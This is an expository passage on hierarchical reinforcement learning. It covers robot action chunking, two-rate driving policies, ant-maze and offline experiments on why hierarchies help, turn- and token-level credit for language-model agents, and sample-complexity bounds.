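Google DeepMind's robots also use a reasoning model separate from the action model. For the 2025 versions, Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned the two models on different data to suit their roles. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. It directs the action model, tracks progress and recognises when a subtask begins and ends, so the robot can move on to the next one. Google DeepMind's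 *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, released in November 2026, still uses a separate reasoning model for multi-step planning.

The reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can also bring the robot to a safe stop if a person comes too close, so its speed affects safety. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that robots must time their reasoning to the speed of the physical world. Parada gives no rates, but a person walking at 1.4 metres a second would come 70 centimetres closer during a half-second delay.

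Imitation learning avoids the non-stationarity that reinforcement learning creates in hierarchies. The target in each training example is a recorded command or label, which doesn't change as the lower level improves, so the upper level's data don't go out of date. But the upper level still depends on the lower level's competence. In Hi Robot, the upper level learns what a human operator did next, but its training includes no information about whether the lower level can do the same.

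### Action chunks and how to join them

Many robot models produce a sequence of motor commands in one go, called an action chunk, which lets a slow model control a fast robot. The system in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has a large network in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot's own computer. Google DeepMind cut the large network's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. Going from a camera image to a chunk takes about 250 milliseconds in total, but the robot receives 50 commands a second. If the system produced one command at a time, finishing each before starting the next, it could issue only 4 a second. Each chunk must therefore supply at least 13 commands to cover the 250 milliseconds.

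A chunk works like an option that does not respond to anything that happens after it starts. Suppose the robot carries out 250 milliseconds of each chunk while it computes the next one. The last command it uses from each chunk is then based on an image that is about half a second old. If somebody is sliding the cup along the table at 20 centimetres a second, the cup will have moved about 10 centimetres since that image was taken.

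Switching from one chunk to the next can also jerk the hand. Suppose the hand is moving forward at 0.5 metres a second, or 1 centimetre per command. The camera takes an image when the hand is at 0, and the new chunk arrives 250 milliseconds later, when the hand is at 12.5 centimetres. The chunk's first command is for a position of 1 centimetre, which would pull the hand backward. The robot can skip the first 12 commands and begin with the thirteenth, which is for 13 centimetres. This works well if the hand has moved as the model predicted.

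Overlapping chunks can also give different commands for the same moment. Temporal ensembling smooths the change from one chunk to the next by averaging these commands. If the old chunk puts the hand at 30 centimetres and the new one at 34, an equally weighted average puts it at 32. Averaging can fail when both plans are good but different. If the old chunk moves the hand to the left of a bottle and the new one moves it to the right, the averaged path may hit the bottle.

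Real-time chunking avoids this by giving the model the commands that the robot will carry out while the model computes. The model then generates a chunk that continues smoothly from those commands. If the robot has already started moving to the left of the bottle, the new chunk tends to continue that way. The drawback is that the robot can't change those commands in response to anything it observes during the computation.

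Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics by imitation too, on thousands of hours of demonstrations by expert human operators, along with text, images and video. On half of the 20 tasks tested with a real two-armed robot, it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. It clearly outperformed two other models that Google DeepMind trained on the same robot data and ran on a workstation in the laboratory, which avoided the delay of communicating with a data centre. After further training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of packing a lunch box, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. The delay therefore didn't prevent precise work. But the three models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the delay hurt performance.

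### Two rates trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train both levels of a two-rate system. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, two policies control a simulated car. Every second, the high-level policy chooses a lane (left, current or right) and a distance ahead, which a formula turns into a smooth curve of points for the car to follow. The low-level policy sets the steering and acceleration every tenth of a second.

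The curve goes out of date as the car moves. Suppose the high-level policy picks a point 30 metres ahead and the car is driving at 12 metres a second. After half a second, the point is 24 metres ahead. If the low-level policy still received "30 metres", it would steer towards a point that kept moving away. The system therefore recalculates the curve from the car's new position at every low-level step, much as HIRO subtracts the progress made from its goals. Once the car has crossed into the left lane, the system also updates the lane choice from "change to the left lane" to "keep to this lane", so that the low-level policy doesn't change lanes twice.

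The low-level policy learns from rewards for speed, safety and smooth control. The high-level policy's reward is usually the average of the low-level rewards over the steps its choice lasts. However, the high-level policy receives crash penalties in full, because averaging would reduce them. For example, a penalty of −10 on one step out of ten would add only −1 to the average.

A separate safety check scores how close the planned curve comes to other cars. If the risk rises above a threshold, the system can replace the planned action with a safer one or end the high-level choice early. Ending it early is a form of interruption triggered by risk instead of by a comparison of option values.

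The researchers trained each method for 2,000 episodes with five random seeds and tested it on a simulated highway and on scenes from HighD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic. The table shows the average total reward per episode, with standard deviations.

| Method | Decision rates | Simulated highway | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy (PPO) | One | 68.2 ± 2.1 | 81.6 ± 3.5 |
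| Two learned levels (Class-HRL) | One | 73.2 ± 0.6 | 89.3 ± 3.1 |
| Path points and control together (RL-PTA) | One | 81.4 ± 2.7 | 95.6 ± 7.0 |
| Learned choices, fixed controller (Gen-H-RL) | Two | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 87.4 ± 5.3 |
| Earlier two-rate design (MHRL-I) | Two | 78.9 ± 5.0 | 94.9 ± 9.0 |
| Earlier two-rate design (Skill-Critic) | Two | 79.3 ± 4.0 | 95.3 ± 8.0 |
| New design, no safety check | Two | 85.0 ± 3.0 | 96.6 ± 6.3 |
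| New design with safety check | Two | 89.1 ± 2.9 | 96.8 ± 5.5 |

The new design did best in both tests, but deciding at two rates was not enough by itself, since the two earlier two-rate designs with learned low levels scored lower than RL-PTA, the best method with one rate. The researchers attribute the new design's lead over these earlier designs to its high-level choices, which combine a lane with a distance, while the earlier designs used only one kind of choice.

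RL-PTA also plans with path points, so it is the closest comparison for the effect of the second rate. Without the safety check, the new design scored 3.6 points more than RL-PTA on the simulated highway, slightly more than one standard deviation. In recorded traffic, which was less crowded, it led by 1 point, well within the variation. The two designs also use different low-level networks, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

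The new design improved the smoothness of the driving more clearly. On the simulated highway, its average steering angle without the safety check was 0.012 radians, compared with 0.024 for RL-PTA and 0.086 for the flat policy. It also drove faster, at 12.7 metres a second against 11.2 for RL-PTA. Adding the safety check cut the collision rate from 0.07 to 0.03 percent. The flat policy had a lower rate of 0.01 percent, but it drove at only 8.9 metres a second and rarely changed lanes.

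All the two-rate methods used the same intervals of 1 second and 0.1 seconds, so the experiments don't show which rates work best. The simulation also leaves out computing time, since each high-level choice takes effect in the same state it was based on. A real car moving at 12.7 metres a second would travel about 1.6 metres while a high-level policy took 125 milliseconds to choose its first curve.

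## When a hierarchy learns better than a single policy

On the simulated car, the design with two decision rates performed only slightly better than the best design with one. The best flat policy is always at least as good as the best hierarchical one, so any advantage of a hierarchy must come from faster learning or less computation.

Researchers usually claim that a hierarchy has four advantages for learning. An agent that follows one plan for many steps explores more widely and can tell more easily which decisions earned the reward. Each level faces a shorter chain of decisions, and skills from one task can help with the next. Most experiments compare a complete hierarchy with a complete flat agent, so they don't separate the effects of these four advantages.

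### Testing each advantage on the ant robot

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, separated these effects on four tasks for the simulated ant robot. AntMaze and AntPush came from the earlier tests of HIRO. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, the ant had to push a small block to a target. HIRO did well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress.

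They first split HIRO's 10-step interval into two settings: the number of steps covered by each of the high-level policy's training records, and the number of steps the ant followed each subgoal while collecting experience. Records longer than one step were crucial on AntMaze and AntPush, but lengthening them further brought no consistent gain. Following subgoals for longer helped somewhat on every task except AntMaze. Even with a new subgoal at every step, HIRO often made progress that flat agents did not, so following each subgoal for longer explained only part of HIRO's advantage.

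Next, they trained a flat agent alongside HIRO, drawing 30 percent of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If subgoals made the learning itself easier, this agent should have lagged behind even with good data. It fell slightly short on AntMaze and otherwise matched HIRO, as long as its value targets included several steps of reward:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 V(s_3)$$

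This target carries information back several steps at once, as Q-learning over options does, and three steps worked best. A flat agent that used multi-step targets but learned only from its own experience still made almost no progress.

Exploration was the remaining explanation, so they built two flat methods that imitate how a hierarchy explores. Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the task reward and another to reach random goals. At fixed intervals, it picks which policy acts, choosing the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task reward and picks one at random for each interval. Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchies on every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble matched them on every task except AntPush.

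Holding each choice for several steps was almost always better than drawing a new one at every step. The benefit is the same as for the robot in the corridor, which reaches an end sooner if it keeps going one way.

Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the hierarchy's advantage on these tasks came from better exploration, which does not require a hierarchy. Liu and Jing's policy-necrosis experiments, in which extra options mainly made up for poor exploration, fit this conclusion. Nachum and colleagues' study covered only four tasks, used fixed intervals and did not test reuse across tasks. Its flat methods also kept one feature of a hierarchy, the use of several separate networks. Merging those into a single network made the methods worse, as did merging HIRO's two levels.

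### Options that make exploration worse

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used much the same four-room maze in which Sutton and colleagues had found that hallway options sped up learning, but they put the goal inside the last room, at least five steps from any doorway. Four options with perfect policies led to the four doorways from anywhere in the maze. An agent that had these options from the beginning learned more slowly than one with only primitive moves.

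Until the agent first finds the goal, all its values are 0 and it chooses at random. With the options added, half of its eight choices send it to a doorway, which undoes any progress towards the goal. Ignoring slips, an agent with only the four moves follows a particular five-step route from a doorway with probability $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024. With the options, the probability is $(1/8)^5$, or 1 in 32,768.

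Options helped when they were introduced after 20 episodes, once the agent had learned something about where the goal was. They also helped from the start if the agent could not use them in the goal's room, but that required the designer to know where the goal was.

Another remedy is to start with very high value estimates, so that the agent keeps trying whatever it has tried least. This removed both the harm and the benefit of options, and an agent with only primitive moves, one learning its options, and one with perfect options all learned equally fast. Even an option that led straight to the goal didn't help, because each agent still had to try every worse choice often enough to learn that it was worse.

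Options that replace primitive actions avoid this problem. An agent that used only options outside the last room and only primitive moves inside it learned very quickly. Each option ended at one of four doorways, so the agent could skip learning about much of the maze.

Jong and colleagues also found that experience replay could account for gains that earlier studies had attributed to options. After 20 episodes, one agent built options by replaying its saved experience and improved sharply, but another improved just as much by replaying the same experience without creating any options.

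### Long tasks learned from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so better exploration cannot explain a hierarchy's gain. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how flat and two-level methods improve with more recordings. They generated up to 1 billion steps for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The four tasks were arranging eight cubes with a simulated arm, two button puzzles, and moving a humanoid through a giant maze.

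All four flat methods failed completely on the eight cubes, and their success rates often levelled off well below 100 percent as the data grew. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, did not fix this, and neither did changes to the learning rate, batch size or training time. The same methods did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle when trained on recordings from the same scripted controller, so data quality was probably not the obstacle.

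Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks, which affects value estimates and policies differently. One-step value learning estimates each state's value from the estimate for the next state, so errors accumulate. They showed this on a combination lock, a row of up to 4,096 states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. In the longest lock, one-step learning relies on a chain of 4,096 estimates, while learning with 64-step targets relies on 64. If each estimate added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the totals would be about 41 and 0.64. In the experiment, the one-step learner's values were much less accurate, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer.

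The policy can also be hard to learn, because the best next action can depend on a distant goal in a complicated way. A high-level policy simplifies this relationship for the low-level policy by giving it a nearby subgoal.

On the large tasks, multi-step targets greatly improved a flat method, so value learning can benefit from a shorter horizon without a hierarchy. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on a different set of tasks, even when both levels were trained only to imitate the recordings. On the task with eight cubes, methods without this split had little or no success.

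A new method, SHARSA, combines the two changes. Its high-level policy proposes several subgoals like those in the recordings, and a value function trained on multi-step rewards picks the best one. The low-level policy then imitates recorded actions that led to such a subgoal. SHARSA and a variant that also uses values to choose low-level actions were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered all four, even with 1 billion steps.

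The tests were idealised because the recordings covered the necessary behaviour and the agents received exact positions instead of camera images. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

These results seem to contradict the ant experiments, where a flat agent with good data learned about as well as HIRO. The tasks may explain the difference. Walking towards a target takes much the same skill wherever the target is, but an arm's next move may depend on the positions of all eight cubes.

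### Distilling the hierarchy into a flat policy

If having two policy levels mainly makes training easier, a flat policy might keep the benefit. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) tests this idea with HIQL, an offline method that trains a high-level and a low-level policy using one learned value function.

The HIQL paper had explained the method's success by the difficulty of comparing single actions when the goal is far away. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so a state $d$ steps away has value $0.99^d$. One step of progress adds about 0.0096 to the value when the goal is 5 steps away, but only 0.000066 when it is 500 steps away. An error of 0.001 in the value network would hide the smaller difference. When the goal is 500 steps away, a high-level policy that picks a subgoal 25 steps closer compares values that differ by about 0.0019.

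To test this explanation, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy by judging its actions on their progress towards a nearby subgoal. It succeeded 55 percent of the time in a large ant maze, compared with 16 percent for an ordinary flat method and 90 percent for HIQL. Clearer comparisons between actions therefore explained about half of HIQL's advantage over the ordinary flat method.

They attribute the rest to the recordings. A recorded action is usually a good way to reach the robot's position 25 steps later, because the robot did end up there, but it is much less likely to be a good way to reach a distant goal. HIQL's low-level policy trains only on nearby goals, so it learns mostly from good examples.

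Their method, SAW, first trains a short-range policy $\pi^{\text{sub}}$ in this way. It then trains a flat policy $\pi$ to copy the short-range one, by minimising

$$e^{\beta\,(V(w,g)-V(s,g))}\; D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,g)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{sub}}(\cdot \mid s,w)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the final goal, $w$ is a state recorded a fixed number of steps after $s$, and $D$ measures how much two action distributions differ. The weight is larger when $w$ is closer to the goal. With $\beta = 3$, a subgoal that raises the value by 0.2 has a weight of 1.82, and one that lowers it by 0.2 has a weight of 0.55. A second term rewards actions that have high values for the final goal. The finished policy takes only the current state and the final goal as inputs.

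The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over eight training runs, or four for the task with camera images.

| Task | Best earlier flat method | HIQL (two levels) | SAW (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 83 | 91 | 90 |
| Ant, giant maze | 16 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 24 | 49 | 46 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 12 | 35 |
| Arm, two cubes | 40 | 6 | 40 |
| Arm, drawer, window and buttons | 51 | 38 | 63 |
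| Ant, giant maze, camera images | 47 | 6 | 10 |

In the first four mazes, HIQL's two-level hierarchy did much better than earlier flat methods, especially on long routes, and SAW kept or increased that lead. With the robot arm, HIQL did worse than the best flat method, so two levels are not generally better, even offline. In the giant maze with camera images as input, value learning became unstable for both HIQL and SAW.

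SAW produces a single flat policy, but that policy learns from a short-range policy during training. Its advantage over HIQL in the giant mazes probably comes from not having to generate subgoals. HIQL must compress its subgoals to make them predictable, and compression loses detail that the low-level policy needs.

Improving only the choice of subgoals may also bring little. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the policies at both levels of HIQL with ones that can represent several plans at once. This clearly improved results when a simple point moved through a maze, but it did not consistently help the ant or the humanoid, whose main difficulty is walking. This is an example of competence dependence, since a better plan cannot make up for poor walking.

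### Language-model agents that learn from turns and tokens

In each turn, a language-model agent writes a response, a program carries out the action in it, and the agent sees the result. If a task takes 20 turns of 200 tokens (pieces of words), the agent makes 4,000 token choices before it finds out whether it succeeded. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) trained such agents on two levels in *ArCHer*. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a high-level value function learns the value of each complete response, and the policy that chooses tokens uses those values as its reward. The agent sets no subgoals, so only the assignment of credit is hierarchical.

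Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate values for both turns and tokens. An advantage here measures how much better a choice turned out than expected. The credit for token $j$ in turn $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A}^{\text{tok}}_k\right)$$

where $\overline{A}^{\text{tok}}_k$ is the average token advantage in that response and $\alpha$ is a weight. Suppose the response as a whole has an advantage of 0.5, and its three tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. Their average is 0.1, so with $\alpha = 1$ the tokens get credits of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The turn's advantage sets the average credit, and the token advantages only divide it up.

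On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 72.8 percent of tasks with this rule, 68.0 percent with turn-level values alone, and 44.8 percent with token-level values alone. Adding the two advantages without subtracting the average lowered the rate to 55.0 percent, so using both levels helps only if they don't both set the overall credit for a response.

VETTA's lead over the best alternative was smaller with a larger model. With 1.5 billion parameters, it led by 5.8 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, and by 6.4 points on WebShop. With 7 billion, the leads were 1.2 and 0.8 points. The reported variation comes from testing the same trained agent several times, so it does not show how much results would differ between training runs.

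Sharing parts of a network across the two levels also helped. One value network with separate outputs for turns and tokens reached 72.8 percent on WebShop, while two independent networks reached 58.4 percent. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists separate networks and separate training objectives as weaknesses of two-level designs, because errors found at one level cannot be used to correct the other. Merging networks hurt HIRO in the ant experiments, so the best arrangement may depend on the method and the size of the network.

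Other agents set explicit subgoals. In *HiPER* (2026), a language model decides at each turn whether to keep its current subgoal, such as "heat the object", or write a new one, and then chooses an action. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that HiPER often replaced subgoals too soon. By the end of training, on more than half of all turns, it dropped a subgoal it had kept for only one turn, a form of option collapse.

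Their method, STAC, lowers the credit for replacing a subgoal after one turn and for keeping one past a preset limit of about eight turns. Unlike the deliberation cost, this penalty applies only to the decision to keep or replace the subgoal and leaves the task reward unchanged. With STAC, subgoals lasted an average of 4.0 turns on ALFWorld and 2.9 on WebShop. The table shows the success rate in percent of each run's best checkpoint, averaged over three training runs.

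| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (flat) | 37.5 | 44.7 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| GiGPO (flat, credit per step) | 59.1 | 51.3 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| HiPER (subgoals) | 83.3 | 61.4 | 28.6 | 1.8 |
| STAC (longer subgoals) | 91.4 | 69.3 | 52.1 | 17.6 |

HiPER beat the flat methods even though its subgoals were often short-lived, so some of its advantage probably comes from writing down a plan or from assigning credit separately to plans and actions. Part of STAC's lead over HiPER comes from a formatting problem in one HiPER run, where the program could no longer parse most of the agent's decisions by the end of training. VETTA used larger models, so comparing its scores with STAC's would not show whether explicit subgoals add anything to two-level credit.

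### Repeated structure and the number of episodes

There is a clearer theoretical reason to expect a gain when parts of a task repeat. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) study problems that contain several copies of the same smaller problem, such as a building with many identical rooms. Under certain assumptions, they prove a limit on how much reward an agent loses while learning if it exploits the repetition. In a building with 100 identical rooms of 25 squares each, such an agent can combine what it learns in every room, so it needs to learn how movement works on 25 squares instead of 2,500. They also give conditions under which planning with options based on this structure is nearly optimal and takes little computation.

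Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare the minimum number of episodes needed with and without a hierarchy. A known result for flat learning says that, on the hardest problems of a given size, the number of episodes needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best return grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

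where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. For a two-level hierarchy, they prove a minimum proportional to the larger of

$$\frac{|S_l|\,|A_h|\,|A|\,H_l^2}{\epsilon^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|S_h|\,|A_h|\,H_h^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

The first is for the low-level policy, which must learn to reach each of $|A_h|$ subgoals from each of its $|S_l|$ states within $H_l$ steps. The second is for the high-level policy, which makes $H_h$ choices per episode. (Both formulas leave out a logarithmic factor.)

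Suppose an agent in the 100-room building has 4 moves, each room has 4 exits, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into 20 choices of 50 steps each. Without $\epsilon$, the flat expression is $2{,}500 \times 4 \times 1{,}000^2 = 10^{10}$. The low-level expression is $25 \times 4 \times 4 \times 50^2 = 10^6$, and the high-level expression is $100 \times 4 \times 20^2 = 160{,}000$. The hierarchy lowers the minimum by a factor of about 10,000. If every room were different, the low level's state would have to include the room, and the advantage would shrink to a factor of 100.

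A lower minimum does not guarantee that any algorithm achieves it. The formula takes the larger of two separate terms, so it leaves out the extra difficulty of training a high-level policy while the low level keeps changing. The agent also approaches the best policy the hierarchy allows, which may be worse than the best flat policy. If the high level's only choice is the final goal, the low level faces the whole problem, and the minimum is no lower than for a flat agent.

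Skills can also make learning harder. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) show that in deterministic tasks with rare rewards, skills help less when solutions are less compressible, meaning that the skills cannot shorten them much. Suppose a task with 4 actions has one solution, 12 actions long. A random guess is right once in $4^{12}$, or about 17 million, tries. Adding two skills gives the agent 6 choices at each point. If three skill calls solve the task, it needs about $6^3 = 216$ tries. If neither skill fits the solution, it needs about $6^{12}$, or 2.2 billion, which is about 130 times as many as without skills.

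### The cost of finding the hierarchy

These calculations assume that someone has already divided the task well. In the four-room maze, options helped because the agent didn't have to explore much of the other rooms. Jong and colleagues ask how an agent could discover those options without first exploring the same rooms, since that exploration would cancel the benefit. They suggest that useful options must carry over from earlier experience, as when an agent that has explored several empty rooms learns to pass straight through new ones.

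If finding the hierarchy costs $D$ steps, and each new task takes $F$ steps for a flat agent and $h$ steps with the hierarchy, the hierarchy pays off once the number of tasks $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{D}{F-h}$$

Suppose the household robot practises for 2 million steps to learn its skills. If it can then learn a new errand in 100,000 steps instead of 300,000, it saves as many steps as it spent practising after 10 errands. If the skills help with only half of the errands and make no difference to the others, this takes 20 errands. If the skills slow learning on average, as the doorway options did in the maze, learning more tasks increases the number of steps lost.

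In several of the experiments above, designers supplied part of the hierarchy, so the agent did not have to discover all of it. Nachum and colleagues had the ant's high-level policy set positions as subgoals, and designers chose the option rewards in Scalable Option Learning. Recordings also take effort to collect, but offline comparisons usually leave this out because the flat methods use the same data.

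Some tasks already divide into suitable levels, so nobody has to discover them. Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, train one policy to restock a used-car business and another to set a price for each arriving customer, decisions that businesses already make at different intervals. When demand and supply were disrupted together, training both policies earned 9.2 percent more profit on average than the best method that adapted only one. Under ordinary conditions, or when only demand or only supply was disrupted, adapting prices alone produced much of the gain.
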